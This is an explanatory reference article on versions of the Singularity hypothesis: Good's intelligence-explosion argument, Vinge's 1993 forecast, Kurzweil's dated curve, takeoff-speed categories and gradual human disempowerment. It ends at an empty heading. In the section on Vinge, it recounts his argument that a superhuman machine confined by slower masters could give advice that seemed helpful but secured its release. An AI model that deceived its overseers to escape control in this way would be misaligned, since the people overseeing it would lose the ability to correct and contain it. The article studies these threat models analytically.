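# Versions of the Singularity hypothesis and what each claims about date and speed

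## The central claim and the terms needed to state it

The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that once artificial intelligence (AI) matches humans at thinking, humans soon stop mattering to the course of events. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would design even cleverer machines. In 1993, Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, forecast the end of the human era. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as a series of premises. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers have added their own versions.

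These versions disagree widely about dates and speed. Some predict human-level AI in the 2020s, while others leave open whether it will take decades or centuries. Some predict that machines will far surpass people within an afternoon, others within ten years. Critics often reject the whole hypothesis because they find one version's date or speed not credible. Whether they are right depends on what the versions have in common.

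### A conditional claim about an interval

The central claim, in its simplest form, is that if human-level AI arrives, humans will lose relevance within a time that is short by historical standards. Human-level AI means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The claim gives no date for such AI and leaves open whether it will ever exist.

Some notation, which is this reference's own, keeps the parts separate. Let H be the date of human-level AI and R the date at which humans cease to matter in some stated sense. Then

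D = R − H

is the time humans have left after H. The Singularity hypothesis is that D is probably short, say under a generation (about 25 years), given that H comes at all. As a probability: P(D < 25 years | H occurs) is well above one half. A timeline is something else, a probability distribution over H. A takeoff forecast is a description of how AI capability grows after H.

Writers in this field have often combined a claim about H with a claim about D. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took two sentences of Vinge's as the epigraph of *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). In the first, Vinge predicts that the means of creating superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years. The second is "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." A reader can reject the thirty-year deadline and still accept that the second event would soon follow the first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated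 the two claims more carefully in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that predates his book of the same name. He wrote that nobody was in a position to know whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. However long it took, he thought the next step, to superintelligence, would probably be much quicker. He used "superintelligence" to mean a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant domain.

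"Soon" needs an upper bound, because the claim would be empty if any delay counted. A bound of one generation allows for a month or fifteen years, but it excludes a world in which people still direct research, earn most of the income and settle the large political questions sixty years after machines could have done all of it. It also excludes a world in which AI reaches roughly human ability, stays there, and becomes one more tool.

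The choice of a generation, rather than ten years or fifty, is partly arbitrary. But farming took millennia to spread and industrialisation took several generations, so a change of that size within one working life would be fast by any historical standard. There is also a partial precedent in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, for which Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts how likely superintelligence was within 2 years and within 30 years of human-level AI, although their question concerned the abilities of machines and not the standing of people. A D of 35 years would be a borderline case, but a D of a century would refute the claim.

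Three imaginary forecasters illustrate the bound. Anna expects human-level AI in 2028 and thinks humans will lose relevance a month later. Boris expects it in 2060 and thinks humans will lose relevance over the following fifteen years, so his R is 2075. Clara agrees with Anna about 2028 but thinks humans will stay relevant for another century, until 2128.

Anna and Boris are 32 years apart on H, and Boris's D is 180 times as long as Anna's, so they would give a government very different advice. Yet both accept the Singularity hypothesis, while Clara, whose H is close to Anna's, rejects it. An argument that 2028 is much too early counts against Anna and Clara but not Boris. An argument that no system could get from human level to vast superiority in a month counts only against Anna. Most disputes over fast and slow takeoff are similar, because they compare values of D that are all within the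 bound, such as days against months or months against a decade. To argue against the hypothesis itself, a critic needs reasons to expect a D of something like Clara's century.

### What humans might cease to matter to

R cannot be dated until someone specifies what humans are losing. This literature discusses at least three losses, which need not happen together.

In research, humans matter for as long as removing them would noticeably slow the work. Bostrom's 2014 book defines a related idea, "crossover", as the point after which an AI system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from work that others do on it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, illustrates how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05% of their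 time. The next improvement then arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, which is a real but negligible feedback effect. Crossover is a weaker condition than human irrelevance, since a project can pass it while people still account for 49% of the progress.

In the economy the natural measure is labour's share of income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled an economy in which computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, or "compute". Employers will not pay a person more than it would cost to have machines do the same work. Wages therefore stay positive, and in the model they are on average higher than before. But they stop rising with output. If C is the compute needed to replicate everything people do and Q is the economy's total compute, then in the long run

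labour's share of income ≤ C / (Q + C).

C is fixed by the size and skills of the population while Q keeps growing, so the share tends to zero. Human work loses relevance, but without mass unemployment. In Fortune's (2026) summary of Restrepo's point, most jobs are too unimportant to be worth automating. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) states that the share tends to zero in every canonical model of automation and growth, but goes on to question the result.

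Restrepo gives no date, but the figures he cites allow a rough estimate. He puts the economy's present capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore total roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸, so Q would have to grow between ten thousand and ten million times before the ceiling on labour's share fell to one half. By his figures, capacity has grown a thousandfold since 2007, or about tenfold every six years. At that pace, the economic D could be 24 to 42 years away even if human-level AI existed today and all the model's assumptions held. This is not a forecast, since the formula gives only a ceiling, so labour's actual share could fall sooner, and human-level AI might itself speed up the building of computers.

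Control is the sense that worries most people, and it is the hardest to measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls humans disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The paper distinguishes two ways in which people now keep economies and states roughly in line with what they want. One is deliberate action, through votes and purchases. The other is that these systems need human labour and thought to function. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to make sure its citizens feel represented. People might stay rich while losing their influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they also struggle to meet basic needs.

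A practical test for human control is whether events would have gone differently if people had wanted something different. If not, elections and board meetings may continue without humans having control in this sense. Humans might lose the ability to change course some years before anyone notices, and by this test R is the date they lose it.

The definitions allow D to be negative. AI might plan and run machine-learning experiments better than any engineer by 2030, while skilled humans remain better at teaching, negotiating and a good deal of legal work until 2033. Human researchers would then become superfluous in AI research three years before human-level AI exists, and D in the research sense would be −3. Something similar could happen in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying for human training in work they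 expect machines to take over, before the machines can do it. Humans might also lose control before human-level AI exists, if officials defer to mediocre systems because those systems are cheap and quick. A negative D more than satisfies the hypothesis, as long as AI is the cause.

### Takeoff: how fast, how smooth and how local

Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to get from a stated starting level, usually about human level, to far beyond it. The best-known categories come from Bostrom's 2014 book, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) and the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord use only two categories, hard and soft. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff of several months as fast, though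 it would be moderate in Bostrom's categories.

| Source | Fast or hard | Moderate | Slow or soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2014 book | minutes to days | months or years | decades or centuries |
| *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff* | minutes, hours or days | no such category | many months or years |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | days, weeks or months | no such category | years or decades |

A takeoff of three years is therefore moderate, soft or slow, depending on the author. Two people can argue about whether takeoff will be "slow" while expecting the same thing. Three years is also shorter than a generation, as is every other duration in the table except the upper end of "decades" and Bostrom's "centuries".

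Bostrom reasons about speed with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Bostrom defines the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. He expects effort to rise after human level, at first because success attracts money and staff, and then, past crossover, because the AI supplies much of the effort itself. He also thinks recalcitrance could well fall, for instance if an AI that can read absorbs the contents of the internet. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely and that a slow one remains possible. Because the equation is true by definition, this conclusion depends on his guesses about the two terms. The reading guide doubts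 that rapid growth around human level means crossover must be near, since effort on promising projects rises all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of its own inputs.

Continuity is separate from speed. In a continuous takeoff, capability passes through every intermediate level, while in a discontinuous one it jumps. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, notes that a continuous takeoff can still become very fast. Machines could even overtake humans quickly without accelerating. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence is a constant X and machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. If all humans fall within a band of width w, machines cross it in w/b years. Suppose adult intelligence ranges from 100 to 110, and machines start at zero and gain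 10 points a year. They would spend ten years below every adult, then pass all of them within a year. To people watching, this would look like a jump, because people pay little attention to differences among machines less intelligent than they are.

Takeoffs also differ in where they happen. Sandberg calls a takeoff local when a single entity or small group gains the capability, and global when the whole economy advances together. D could be short in either case. The distinction matters mostly for control, because a local takeoff could give one project power over everyone else, while a global one leaves many parties with comparable machines.

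### When takeoff speed and D come apart

*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff* points out, as much of the debate does not, that takeoff speed is the rate at which the machines' intelligence changes, not the rate at which people see the world change. D depends on the world.

Suppose a system goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, and it is built to explain the options to legitimate governments, wait for their decision and do what they ask. A century later, people still choose its goals. A takeoff of seven days is fast on any of the scales above. In the research sense D is about a week, because no human scientist contributes anything after that. In the control sense D is more than a hundred years, and the Singularity hypothesis is false. A sceptic could object that the arrangement would not last, because people who cannot follow the system's reasoning end up approving whatever it recommends.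 The sceptic may be right, but the speed of the takeoff does not settle whether people would keep control.

Suppose AI reaches human level, then improves slightly each year for thirty years without ever becoming remotely godlike. Copies are cheap and can run around the clock. Firms that keep people in charge lose customers to firms that don't. Governments and media also stop keeping people in charge, and after fifteen years human wishes have little effect on what happens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without a jump in capability or a plot by the machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, likewise contrasts the gradual loss of human influence in them with the sudden seizure of control in older accounts. The takeoff is slow by Bostrom's categories, and D is fifteen years, the same as Boris's.

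Cotton-Barratt and Ord show how easily two ways of timing takeoff can be merged. They define its speed as the time from near-human AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas or, they add in brackets, to a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. These two endpoints, a level of capability and a loss of human relevance in the economy, could be years apart.

The number of years is disputed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society into three stages. It describes a camp of "economic skeptics" who may well expect human-level systems soon but think factories, robots, regulators and organisations' habits will delay the consequences. Their position seems similar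 to Clara's, but the report gives their date for economic transformation as the 2040s or later. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, transformation in the 2040s would put D between ten and twenty years, provided it also meant the loss of human relevance, which it need not. On these assumptions, D could fall outside the bound only if transformation came after the 2040s.

### The word "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the subject in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, who was a founder of computer science and of game theory. In one sentence, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam did not record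 which of them used the word. He gave no date or rate, and he did not mention machine intelligence, although the same obituary discusses von Neumann's work on computing and on a theory of automata.

Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term. In the theory of complex functions, it means a point where the function has no limit, not even infinity, and comes arbitrarily close to every possible value in any neighbourhood of the point, however small. A growth curve that goes to infinity at a finite time T, such as 1/(T − t), has a simpler kind of singularity called a pole. If Ulam chose "essential" for its technical meaning, his image was closer to unpredictability than to infinite speed, but he may simply have meant "fundamental".

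Later writers used the word in different ways. Sandberg counted nine meanings, and three ideas among them matter here. The mathematical meaning is that some quantity goes to infinity at a finite date, as happens in certain equations. The predictive meaning is a horizon past which people today cannot foresee events. The historical meaning is a change from one era to another that differs in kind, such as one in which humans no longer run things. Vinge presented the name as an analogy in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. The word is now used so loosely that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could say in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity" while describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

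In the Singularity hypothesis, "singularity" has only its historical meaning. Sandberg complained that the name had led people to assume a mathematical singularity and dismiss the subject as unphysical, when few if any proponents believed in infinite progress. Restrepo's model is a counterexample to that dismissal, because its economy grows exponentially, with no mathematical singularity, yet labour's share of income still goes to zero. The predictive meaning is also a poor substitute for the historical one, because a future can be impossible to foresee while people are still in charge of it, as most of the past was to those who lived before it.

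Bostrom's 2009 essay may confuse readers who go back to the sources, because he used "the singularity hypothesis" for only one scenario. In it, a "seed AI" designs a smarter version of itself, each cycle runs faster than the last, and radical superintelligence follows within weeks or hours. This is close to Anna's forecast without her date. In the essay's next paragraph, he wrote that the transition from human level to superintelligence would be pivotal whether it happened abruptly or more gradually with many parties involved.

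## Good's argument of 1965 and Vinge's forecast of 1993

The idea behind Bostrom's "seed AI", a machine that designs a better machine, is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 Alan Turing thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and should be expected to take control eventually. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, and credits Good with describing the specific mechanism in 1959. Good named it the "intelligence explosion" in 1965. His version became the standard one, although he claimed less than many readers attribute to him.

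### Good's argument step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave most of his space to a theory of how brains represent meaning, because he thought that nobody could design such a machine without understanding human thought better. The famous argument takes three sentences near the beginning. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
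2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

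Step 3 follows from the first two, because a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats everyone at designing machines. Engineers also need prototypes, measurements and factories, so a critic could say that designing machines is only partly intellectual. That objection is a reason to expect slower progress, but Good had not said how fast progress would be.

Good's five steps don't specify how long anything takes. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of redesigns fits within two years. If each redesign takes thirty years instead, ten take three centuries. The steps also don't specify the size of the improvements. If the first adds one unit of ability, the second half a unit, the third a quarter and so on, every machine is better than its predecessor, yet the total gain never reaches two units.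 All of these cases are consistent with steps 1 to 3, so Good had not justified the word "unquestionably" in step 4.

The explosion also matters less to how human intelligence compares with that of machines than its fame suggests. By definition, the first ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human even if it never designed anything.

A more serious gap is at the start. Good's machine is well above human level, and he does not say how people would get from human-level AI to a machine of that kind. If U is the date of the first ultraintelligent machine, then

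D = (U − H) + (R − U),

and Good's argument is only about what happens after U. If the first interval lasted sixty years, the Singularity hypothesis would be false even if everything after U went as he expected. A defender can narrow the gap by weakening the definition. Step 3 needs a machine that is better than its designers at designing machines, and it does not matter whether the machine is also better at law or poetry. Such a machine might exist before human-level AI does.

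In step 5, people lose their relevance in research if they need make no further inventions. Good does not conclude that they also lose control, because he makes the benefit conditional on the machine's docility. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, organism.earth's page of extracts from the paper, omits that condition from the end of the sentence without marking the cut, which makes Good sound much more confident. He was not forecasting humanity's defeat either, since his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

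### Whether the failed date matters

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. According to his footnote, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he finished amending the text in May 1964, so he was allowing about 36 years. The century ended without anything close to the machine he had defined.

Good's forecast was about when an ultraintelligent machine would be built, and his argument is about what would happen afterwards. Nobody built such a machine in the twentieth century, so the forecast did not come true and the argument was not tested.

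Good did, however, evidently underestimate how hard it is to design an intelligent machine, which is indirect evidence about speed. If the task was harder for people than he thought, it may also be harder for their machines, and each redesign may take longer. This is a weak reason to move some probability from the one-year case to the thirty-year case, because people did all the work during those 36 years and the argument concerns what happens once machines do it. The failed forecast should lower confidence in Good's judgement about speed, but it does not refute any of the five steps.

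### Vinge's four claims

Vinge knew about this record of missed dates when he wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He mentions the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that would keep receding, he gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The essay makes four claims.

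The first is that technology can produce greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge lists four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes in effect superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the first route is plainly a claim about AI. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. His Singularity could therefore happen without human-level AI.

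The second is the window from 2005 to 2030. Vinge based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which he thought the first three routes depended. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as Vinge's window. A minority thought computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If computers doubled in power every eighteen months, closing that gap would take about fifty years, until about 2042.

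In *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint of the essay with comments from 2003, Vinge still calls the window reasonable. As of October 2026, it has four years left. But he had also written in 1993 that he believed the event would occur within thirty years, and it had not occurred by 2023.

The third claim is that the human era ends shortly afterwards. Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine like Good's would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He gave two reasons why such a machine would not stay docile.

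Vinge argues that confining a superhuman machine would fail. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, the prisoner could devise advice that seemed helpful but led to release, and five years would seem to the masters like less than three minutes. He also argues that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer machines without them.

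The first reason shows that a machine would be hard to confine against its will, but not that it would resist confinement. The second does not depend on what machines want, but it assumes that safety always requires a significant sacrifice and that nobody can enforce an agreement to make it. Neither reason includes a date.

The fourth claim is that nobody can predict what comes after.

Most of these claims could be false without making the others false. The window depends on both the first claim and a hardware forecast, so it fails if either is wrong. The end of the human era requires one of the routes to succeed, at any date. Unpredictability also requires superhuman intelligence, but no particular date or speed.

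The meaning of "the end of the human era" depends more on the route to superhuman intelligence than on the date. If people amplify their own minds, the beings in charge afterwards may be former humans. Vinge thought the best hope was for humans to become their own successors and treat those who stayed as they were kindly. Unaltered people would still lose relevance, but to enhanced people rather than to AI. The Singularity hypothesis covers only part of what Vinge meant by a Singularity.

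### How sudden the change would be

In 1993 Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution and wrote that it might come "in the blink of an eye". He thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, and that the world would be in the "Post-Human era" a month or two later, or even a day or two.

Vinge's reason is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests adaptations in the world, one generation at a time, but people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would bring another change as large.

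In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on the idea, published as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Hanson read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up with the processors involved. He replied that even if this were true, Vinge's timing would not follow unless someone also specified how much faster progress becomes.

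The missing number makes a large difference. If minds become a million times faster and progress speeds up in proportion, a century of progress takes 53 minutes. If progress grows only with the tenth root of speed, it becomes about four times faster, and the same century takes 25 years. Both cases are consistent with Vinge's claim that faster minds bring faster progress.

The philosopher Max More, another of the commentators, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, because a fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. More rejected Vinge's idea for this reason, though he granted that such a pace would be rapid by historical standards. His objection to gains within weeks or hours is persuasive, but gains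 over years, or even two decades, would fall within the bound of a generation. His stronger point against the Singularity hypothesis is that superintelligent machines would have to work with people, which might keep people economically relevant however clever the machines became.

Vinge was less committed to a sudden change than the 1993 essay suggests. In his reply to the commentators, *Singularity* (1998), he allowed for a hard takeoff, a soft one or no Singularity. He ranked some scenarios, though he called it foolish to bet. A very hard takeoff through finely distributed computer systems came first. In the second, programmers never learn to manage complexity, so there is no Singularity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a scenario called Metaman. Metaman would probably be a very gentle takeoff, and a listener at a 1982 conference thought it had already happened centuries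 ago.

The comments of 2003 give durations for two kinds of takeoff. In a hard takeoff, the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, or roughly two weeks. A soft takeoff takes decades, perhaps more than a century. Because Vinge timed the transfer of control rather than the growth of ability, his takeoff is close to D in the control sense. If machines reached human level and then took 120 years to gain control, Vinge could still call the result a Singularity, but it would not fit the Singularity hypothesis because D would be far longer than a generation.

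Vinge gave a much shorter figure when taking questions after a talk in 2007. Stewart Brand, the host, asked how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it. "About four hours," Vinge answered. However seriously he meant it, his answer was about a dangerous interval within a takeoff, not the whole takeoff.

### Foreseeing irrelevance without foreseeing anything else

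Vinge called the event a singularity because it would be "a point where our models must be discarded". Taken literally, this undermines his third claim, which depends on whether people still matter after the event. If every model fails after that point, so do the models used to predict that humans will lose. Superhuman minds might refer each decision back to a human parliament or leave the solar system, and nobody in 1993 would have had grounds to call either outcome unlikely.

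Bostrom, who also took part in the 1998 debate, pointed out a related problem. If nobody can foresee anything after the event, nobody can tell which efforts would help it go well, so there is no reason to try. Yet Vinge wanted people to try, and compared them to someone at the top of an avalanche slope who can still choose where to give the first push.

The best reply on Vinge's behalf is that we can predict who will make the decisions without predicting what they will decide. Because a chess grandmaster is so much more skilled than a beginner, he cannot foresee her moves but can foresee that he will lose. Similarly, superhuman intelligence could make the details of the future obscure while making it clear that people will not be running it.

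This reply works only if the forecaster knows something about the aims of those involved. The beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win. If she were his teacher and had decided to let him win, his forecast would be wrong even though the difference in skill was the same. The gap in ability may be enough for a forecast about research, because if machines do the research and are far better at it, human contributions will hardly affect the result. A forecast about control also requires knowing what the machines will pursue, or what pressures will act on whoever builds and uses them.

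Vinge does offer such premises in his arguments about confinement and competition. But those arguments are models of how minds and rivals behave, and he applies them to the world after the Singularity, so he can keep them only if some models still hold there.

The people who build the machines will influence where events start, and most of them would presumably prefer to stay in charge. One therefore can't avoid the problem by appealing to ignorance and arguing that humans are in charge in very few of the countless ways the future could go. That argument treats the outcome as a random draw.

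In 1998, Vinge gave up the literal claim that the future would be unknowable, writing that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In *Singularity* (1998), a post to the same debate, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The weaker claim allows forecasts that humans will become irrelevant, but also forecasts that they will not. Bostrom argued that if the builders of a superintelligence made no serious mistake, it would have the values they gave it, so knowing those values would help predict what it did. If the builders valued human self-government, one could predict that people would remain in control. The Singularity hypothesis is therefore stronger without the unpredictability claim, and needs separate reasons to think that humans will lose control.

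### What Vinge counted as evidence against a Singularity

Vinge also suggested in 1993 how his forecast might fail. If machine intelligence proved impossible, or if brains were far more powerful than most people thought, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. Restrepo's figures for the growth of computing capacity since 2007 show no such levelling off.

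By 2003 he thought that software was the stronger objection. People might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never learn to organise it. He expressed the worry as a half-joking law, on which the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, grows with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, h:

E = k log h.

If hardware doubles at regular intervals, log h rises by the same amount each time, so exponential progress in hardware yields only linear progress in software. Linear progress would be slow, but it could still produce machines that surpass people, as in Sandberg's linear takeover. Vinge's law rules out superhuman machines only if hardware stops improving before software reaches human level.

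He added that assumption in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), the notes for the talk that Brand hosted. He defines the Singularity there as the creation of beings who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and compares our grasp of later events to a flatworm's grasp of opera. He then describes an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which software projects that try to exploit better hardware fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Large automated systems cause disasters. Buyers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, fails without having reached a physical limit. Data storage is among the last things to stagnate. In 2040, ageing enthusiasts in retirement homes are still waiting for the Singularity.

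Vinge did not expect this. In his notes he calls the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. In his summary of the talk, Brand reports that Vinge called it the most likely outcome overall. That is a stronger claim, because the notes leave open whether a catastrophe is more likely.

Vinge considered three futures without a Singularity: one that ends in nuclear war, a long golden age, and a cycle of disasters and recoveries. The golden age might last 20,000 or 50,000 years, and he thought it reasonable that the species would eventually become "something greater" even then. He evidently did not count so slow a change as a Singularity, although he never said exactly how fast it had to be.

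Every symptom on Vinge's list is evidence that superhuman machines are not coming. Failed software projects and stagnant hardware would push H back, perhaps forever, but would be little evidence about D. The third claim could be tested directly only if such machines arrived and people stayed in control for generations afterward, a future Vinge did not include among his three.

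## Kurzweil's dated Singularity on a smooth curve

Vinge gave a 25-year range for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and thought the change itself might take only days. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gives more precise dates but expects a smoother change. He predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, with progress following a continuous curve through both dates. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Such a period has no obvious starting point, so he needed another way to choose a year.

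### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from the law he proposes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argues that an evolutionary process uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so its pace increases exponentially. He counts both biological evolution and technology as such processes. Success also attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but then another takes over.

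Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He seems to credit each decade with the pace reached at its end, because continuous doubling gives about 14,800. The larger problem is that nobody has a unit for measuring technical progress in general.

Kurzweil measured computing by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and plotted it for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. This number doubled every three years before 1950, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and about every year by 2000.

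The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, has a simple model of this pattern. Let V be computing power per dollar, W knowledge of how to build computers, and N spending on computing. Kurzweil assumes that

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV.

If N is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially, knowledge grows as a double exponential, in which the growth rate also rises exponentially. Both curves are finite at every date. Kurzweil also considers dW/dt = W², under which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. He rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data fit a double exponential.

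### From computing power to 2029

The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11),

where S is calculations per second per $1,000 and Y is the year. To date a machine as powerful as a brain, he needs a value of S for the brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. The appendix uses 10¹⁶, which he considers enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does.

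Setting S to 10¹⁶ requires 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) to equal 4.5, which happens at the beginning of 2023. The appendix also gives an estimate of 10¹⁹ for a simulation that includes the important details of every neuron and connection. With that estimate, the power of 3.4 must equal 5, which happens in mid-2031. So if the brain needs 1,000 times as much computation as Kurzweil assumed, the date is less than nine years later. A requirement 1,000 times smaller gives a date of 2013.

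The date moves so little because a factor of 1,000 is only about ten doublings, and on his curve computing power doubles in under a year by then. If it doubled every two years, the same error would move the date by about twenty years. The projection also assumes hardware specialised for neural-network calculations, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary chips.

Kurzweil's dates also depend on his $1,000 budget. On his curve, a laboratory willing to spend $1 million could have bought 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2023. An underestimate of the brain's computing power therefore delays cheap human-level AI much more than it delays the first human-level AI.

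Kurzweil accepts that hardware is not enough without the right software, so his date of 2029 also depends on when that software arrives. He expected to get it by reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected effective models of all of them by the mid-2020s. He expected that a few years later a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and cannot tell which is which.

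Kurzweil's argument is much weaker on software than on hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a forecasting research project's reconstruction of his argument, objects that he shows that software progress is fast in some sense but never measures it in years. Exponentially more data about the brain does not necessarily bring exponentially more understanding of it.

### Why 2045

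Kurzweil calls human-level AI "just the precursor" to the Singularity. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he sets the date at 2045 because he expects the artificial intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation from the book. Kurzweil estimates that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and he expects the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030. On these figures, the hardware built in one year matches the capacity of all living human brains in the early 2030s, but Kurzweil does not think this change is profound enough to be the Singularity. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new hardware has a billion times the capacity of all living human brains.

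His own formula puts that second point in late 2048, and in 2045 it falls short by a factor of about 40. The gap of four years matters less than the choice of a billion. With spending held at $1 trillion a year, the formula gives these dates for other thresholds:

| New computing power per year, relative to all human brains | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 10¹⁷ | 2026 |
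| a thousand times | 10²⁰ | 2034 |
| a million times | 10²³ | 2042 |
| a billion times | 10²⁶ | 2049 |
| a trillion times | 10²⁹ | 2055 |

If the brain estimate is 1,000 times too low, each threshold moves to the date in the row below it, so the billionfold mark moves to 2055. AI Impacts sees no reason why the events of the mid-2040s would transform human life but those of the early 2030s would not. It suggests that the billionfold mark might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened.

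The curve stays smooth through 2045. According to the formula, computing power per dollar grows 2.69-fold in the preceding year and 2.73-fold in the following one. Kurzweil writes in the book that growth will look almost vertical to people at the time but that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised his use of exponential growth, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and not a point of infinity.

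Kurzweil also expects machines to redesign themselves, but he sees this as continuing an old trend rather than starting an explosion, as Good argues it would. Disproving a sudden explosion would therefore not refute Kurzweil's forecast. He raises the objection that progress must slow down once it becomes too fast for people to follow, and replies that machines will be doing the work by then.

For Kurzweil, the Singularity comes when unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. If they also lose relevance in research at that point, his D is 16 years, from 2029 to 2045. This is close to Boris's 15, although Kurzweil's H is close to Anna's.

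### Whether merging keeps humans relevant

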